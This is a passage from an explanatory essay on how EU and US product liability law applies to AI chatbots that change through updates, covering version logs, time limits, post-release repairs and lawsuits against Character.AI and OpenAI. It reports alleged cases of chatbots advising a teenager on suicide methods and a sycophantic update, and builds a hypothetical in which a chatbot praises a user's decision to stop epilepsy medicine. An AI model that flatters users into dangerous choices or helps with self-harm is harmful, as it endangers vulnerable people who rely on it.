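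A substantially modified product counts as new from the moment of the change, even if the change came from an update or an AI system's continuous learning. Anyone who modifies a product in this way outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it becomes liable as a manufacturer. This could include a company that fine-tunes another developer's open model to remove its refusals and sells the result. The company can defend itself by proving that the harm came from a part its modification did not affect.

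### Version logs as evidence

A user rarely knows which version gave an answer or how the provider had tested it. Article 9 therefore lets a claimant who has made a plausible case obtain relevant evidence from the provider, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The provider may also have to compile a new document, such as a list of every change to the system prompt between two dates. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who sees a document.

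Germany's bill allows requests for design records, test materials and monitoring data only once a lawsuit is under way, according to Mondaq's *Key Changes In The Revised German Product Liability Act*.

The court presumes that the product was defective if the provider doesn't hand over the evidence, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The recitals give the example of a product that lacks a legally required logging function. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the neural network works. The provider can rebut any of these presumptions.

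This leaves a gap when a provider never kept a version log, because it has nothing to withhold. The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems don't cover an ordinary chatbot. The claimant might then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty. But the lack of a log would also hurt the provider, since it could not show that the claimant had used a safer version. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) advises life science companies to establish who can change each safety-critical digital element, who reviews its performance and who decides on a remedy. The same advice would suit a chatbot provider.

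With a good log, an expert can replay the user's conversation on both versions. Suppose the old version encourages the user to stop taking a medicine in 2% of replays, and the updated version does so in 20%. The share of the new version's harmful answers that the update accounts for is

(20 − 2) / 20 = 90%

If the update had raised the rate only to 3%, the share would be a third. US civil courts usually require claimants to show that their claim is more likely than not to be true, so a claimant who blames the update alone would need the rate to have more than doubled. This matters less under the EU directive, because the provider is responsible for both versions. Under both US and EU law, the claimant must also show that the answer led them to stop taking the medicine.

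### Time limits for a product that never stops changing

An injured person has three years to sue from when they know, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. The right to sue also ends ten years after the product's launch or its last substantial modification. This limit extends to 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, such as a cancer found 15 years after faulty software set too high a dose of radiation.

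The ten-year limit suits a product that stays the same after sale, such as a kettle, better than a chatbot that its provider keeps updating. Suppose a provider launches a chatbot in March 2027 and changes it only through updates too small to be substantial. One of these updates causes a user's injury in August 2038. On a literal reading of the directive, the user's right to compensation ended in March 2037, before the injury. A court could avoid this by finding that the updates together amounted to a substantial modification, but the user would need a record of eleven years of changes to argue it.

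### National laws

The directive takes effect through national laws, which were due by 9 December 2026. By June, only Hungary had adopted one, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany, Finland, Czechia, Slovakia, Lithuania, Croatia, the Netherlands, Denmark, Poland and Sweden had published drafts. Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson found on 4 December that it had not published a draft. If a country is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive against a company, but judges must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can.

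The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive to fill gaps in the ordinary rules, but the Commission withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Claims outside product liability therefore still depend mostly on each country's law. In Britain, the Law Commission is consulting until 14 January 2027 on whether to treat software and AI as products.

### Whether a chatbot is a product in the United States

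American courts have no equivalent of the EU's definition, so companies dispute whether strict product liability applies to chatbots. If it doesn't, claimants can still sue for negligence, but they have to show that the company was careless.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot app Character.AI, alleging that the app's dangerous design had led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to die by suicide. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of her claims to continue. Conway treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Judges assume at that stage that the allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app was defective or had caused the death.

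A court will probably never decide that question in Garcia's case, because the company, its founders and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it. The defendants also settled four other cases, and ABC 17 News reported that the terms were not immediately available.

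Conway's distinction between design choices and ideas could work well for updates. A reward signal that favours flattery and a memory feature that keeps returning to a user's despair are both design choices, while a single wrong opinion looks more like an idea. But the distinction is hard to apply, because a chatbot's design harms people mostly through what the chatbot tells them.

The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) reports their allegation that ChatGPT advised him on methods and offered to help draft a suicide note. That October, they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had twice loosened its rules for such conversations before he died. OpenAI responded that Raine's misuse of the platform had caused his actions, according to *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed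 For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025). No court has decided which account is right.

In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated Raine's case with eleven others, over his family's opposition, and paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order re* (2026)). In the latest reported step, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)).

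The plaintiffs who asked for coordination argued that their cases involved the "same AI product (and even version)". *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law Project, one of the groups representing them, identifies the product as GPT-4o. But OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times under the same name. Raine died on 11 April 2025, nearly two weeks before the sycophantic update, so that update can't have contributed to his death. Another case concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and himself in August 2025, months after OpenAI rolled back the update. The court will need OpenAI's version records to know whether evidence about one death is relevant to the other.

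Two later disputes have not settled whether a chatbot is a product either. In April 2026 a federal judge, Richard Seeborg, decided only that Soelberg's estate could sue OpenAI separately from his mother's estate, with the two cases running side by side (Legal Newsline, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). In lawsuits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a product, and that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and on 25 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). Conway's ruling doesn't bind the judge in that case.

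State governments have found a way to avoid the question by suing under consumer laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts. They allege that OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe even though its design endangered children and other vulnerable people, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are less independent than their number suggests.

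Congress could pass a law that settles who is liable. In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and its status may have changed since.

### Warnings and repairs after release

Many US states require a seller to warn people about a danger that emerges after the sale. Under the Restatement, this duty arises if a reasonable seller would give a warning, which depends on four conditions:

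- The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
- It can identify the people at risk, who probably don't know about it.
- It can reach them, and they can act on the warning.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the cost of warning them.

A kettle maker often fails the second condition because it has no list of owners. A chatbot provider can put a message on every user's screen within hours, at almost no cost, so it has much less excuse for not warning them. But the Restatement imposes no general duty to recall or repair a product already sold, unless the government orders a recall or the seller volunteers one. It is unclear how this rule applies to a hosted chatbot, because a provider that leaves a known fault in place is still supplying the faulty system in every new conversation.

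Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally prevents an injured person from using a company's repair of a product after the injury to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. A court may admit the repair for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the company denies that one was. The rule doesn't cover repairs made before the injury, and many courts don't extend it to the internal investigation that led to the repair.

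California's state courts apply a narrower rule. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court allowed evidence of later repairs in strict liability cases. The coordinated ChatGPT cases are in a California court, so changes OpenAI made after a death could become evidence against it.

Under the EU directive, a court can't find the earlier version defective solely because of a later update, but may take a recall or another safety intervention into account.

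### One injury under both systems

Suppose a provider launches a chatbot in March 2027. In June the provider ships an update that makes the chatbot warmer and more willing to agree with users. In August a woman with epilepsy tells the chatbot that she is tired of her medicine and has decided to stop taking it. The chatbot praises her decision, and she has a seizure and fractures her skull. In September the provider fixes the fault.

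| Date in 2027 | EU, under the new directive | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **March:** launch | The directive applies, and the ten-year limit starts | The launch version was safe, so a strict time-of-sale rule would favour the provider |
| **June:** update | The provider loses the later-defect defence. If the update is a substantial modification, a new ten-year limit starts | She can argue that the update was a new distribution, or that the provider tested it carelessly |
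| **August:** injury | She has three years from learning about the injury, the defect and the provider, and can ask the court for the version log | The time limit depends on the state. If the provider knew about the fault in July, it may have had a duty to warn her |
| **September:** repair | The repair can count as evidence, but can't prove the defect on its own | A federal court would generally exclude it as proof of a defect. A California court could admit it for strict liability |

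The European claim is stronger because it doesn't depend on when the fault appeared or whether the chatbot is a product. The American claim could still be worth more if it succeeded, since US juries can award large sums for suffering and sometimes add punitive damages.

If the launch had taken place in November 2026 and everything else had stayed the same, nothing would change in the United States. In Europe, the case would depend on whether the June 2027 update was a substantial modification. If it was, the chatbot would count as a new product from that month and the new directive would apply. Otherwise, the 1985 directive would still govern, and the provider could argue that the defect didn't exist at launch and might also dispute that a hosted chatbot is a product.

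Jones Day states that a substantial modification "or update" after the date may bring an older product under the new rules. This is broader than the recitals, which cover only substantial modifications made through updates. The woman could argue that the update is itself a new product because it is software. But if every update counted as a new product, the separate rule for substantial modifications would have little purpose.

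*Same Rules; Different Routes* (Eversheds Sutherland, 2026) explains that the old and new rules will therefore run side by side. A provider that released a chatbot before the deadline has a reason to keep the chatbot's name, describe later changes as minor and point to a first risk assessment that covered almost everything in advance. A separately named model released in 2027 would more easily count as a new product. For an older chatbot, the most valuable documents may be that first assessment and the results of safety tests before and after each update.

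### How liability affects the next update

Liability is meant to make providers take more care by making them pay for the harm they cause. Suppose extra tests before an update cost €2 million and reduce the chance of a serious fault from 3% to 1%. The fault would do €150 million of harm, so the tests prevent an expected €3 million of harm. A provider that pays for all the harm saves money by running them. If victims recover only half of their losses, the tests save the provider only €1.5 million in expected compensation, so it has a financial reason to skip them. Liability alone justifies the tests only if victims recover more than two-thirds of their losses. Rules on disclosure and presumptions therefore affect safety as well as fairness, because they make victims more likely to recover what they are owed.

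There is some evidence that lawsuits change products. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, about a year after Garcia sued. Regulators and lawmakers were also pressing the company at the time, so the lawsuits may not have been decisive. Because the cases settled, other developers have no verdict from them on which features a jury would consider defective.

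Rule 407 is based on the common worry that companies will avoid repairs that look like admissions, but the court in *Ault* thought it unrealistic to expect a mass producer to leave a dangerous product unrepaired and invite many more lawsuits. That reasoning is convincing for a chatbot. If a fault injures ten people a month, delaying the repair to protect the company against the first ten claims would add ten more every month, and the later claimants could prove that the company knew about the fault.

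The effect on candour is more worrying. A provider can repair a fault without announcing it. A release note that reads "fixed a problem in which the chatbot encouraged users to stop their medicine" would help those users, but their lawyers could also use it to work out what to look for. A tester who writes that a new version "feels off" creates a document that a court may later order the company to produce, so managers might ask staff to raise such concerns by phone instead.

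Good records can help a provider defend against a negligence claim by showing that it was careful. Under strict liability, care is no defence, so the provider gains less from keeping them. Requiring version logs and dated notices of safety repairs by law would be better than hoping that liability will encourage them. Lawmakers could also stop claimants from using the notice itself as proof of a defect, but still let them use the test results behind it.

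Liability may also delay or prevent useful releases, since people who would have benefited from an update rarely sue over its absence. The EU directive partly corrects this by allowing a provider to be held liable for the lack of a safety update as well as for a bad one. It also gives small software suppliers some protection. A larger manufacturer that builds their software into its product can agree by contract not to recover from them what it pays to a victim. The victim can still sue either company, regardless of any contract.

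The directive's emphasis on control gives manufacturers an odd incentive to give up the ability to update their products, because they then regain the later-defect defence for faults that arise afterwards. The provider of a hosted chatbot can't do this without closing its service, but the maker of a cheap talking toy could sell it without any way to update it. This would be a risky way to save money, because the maker would remain liable for every fault the toy had at launch and could not repair them remotely.
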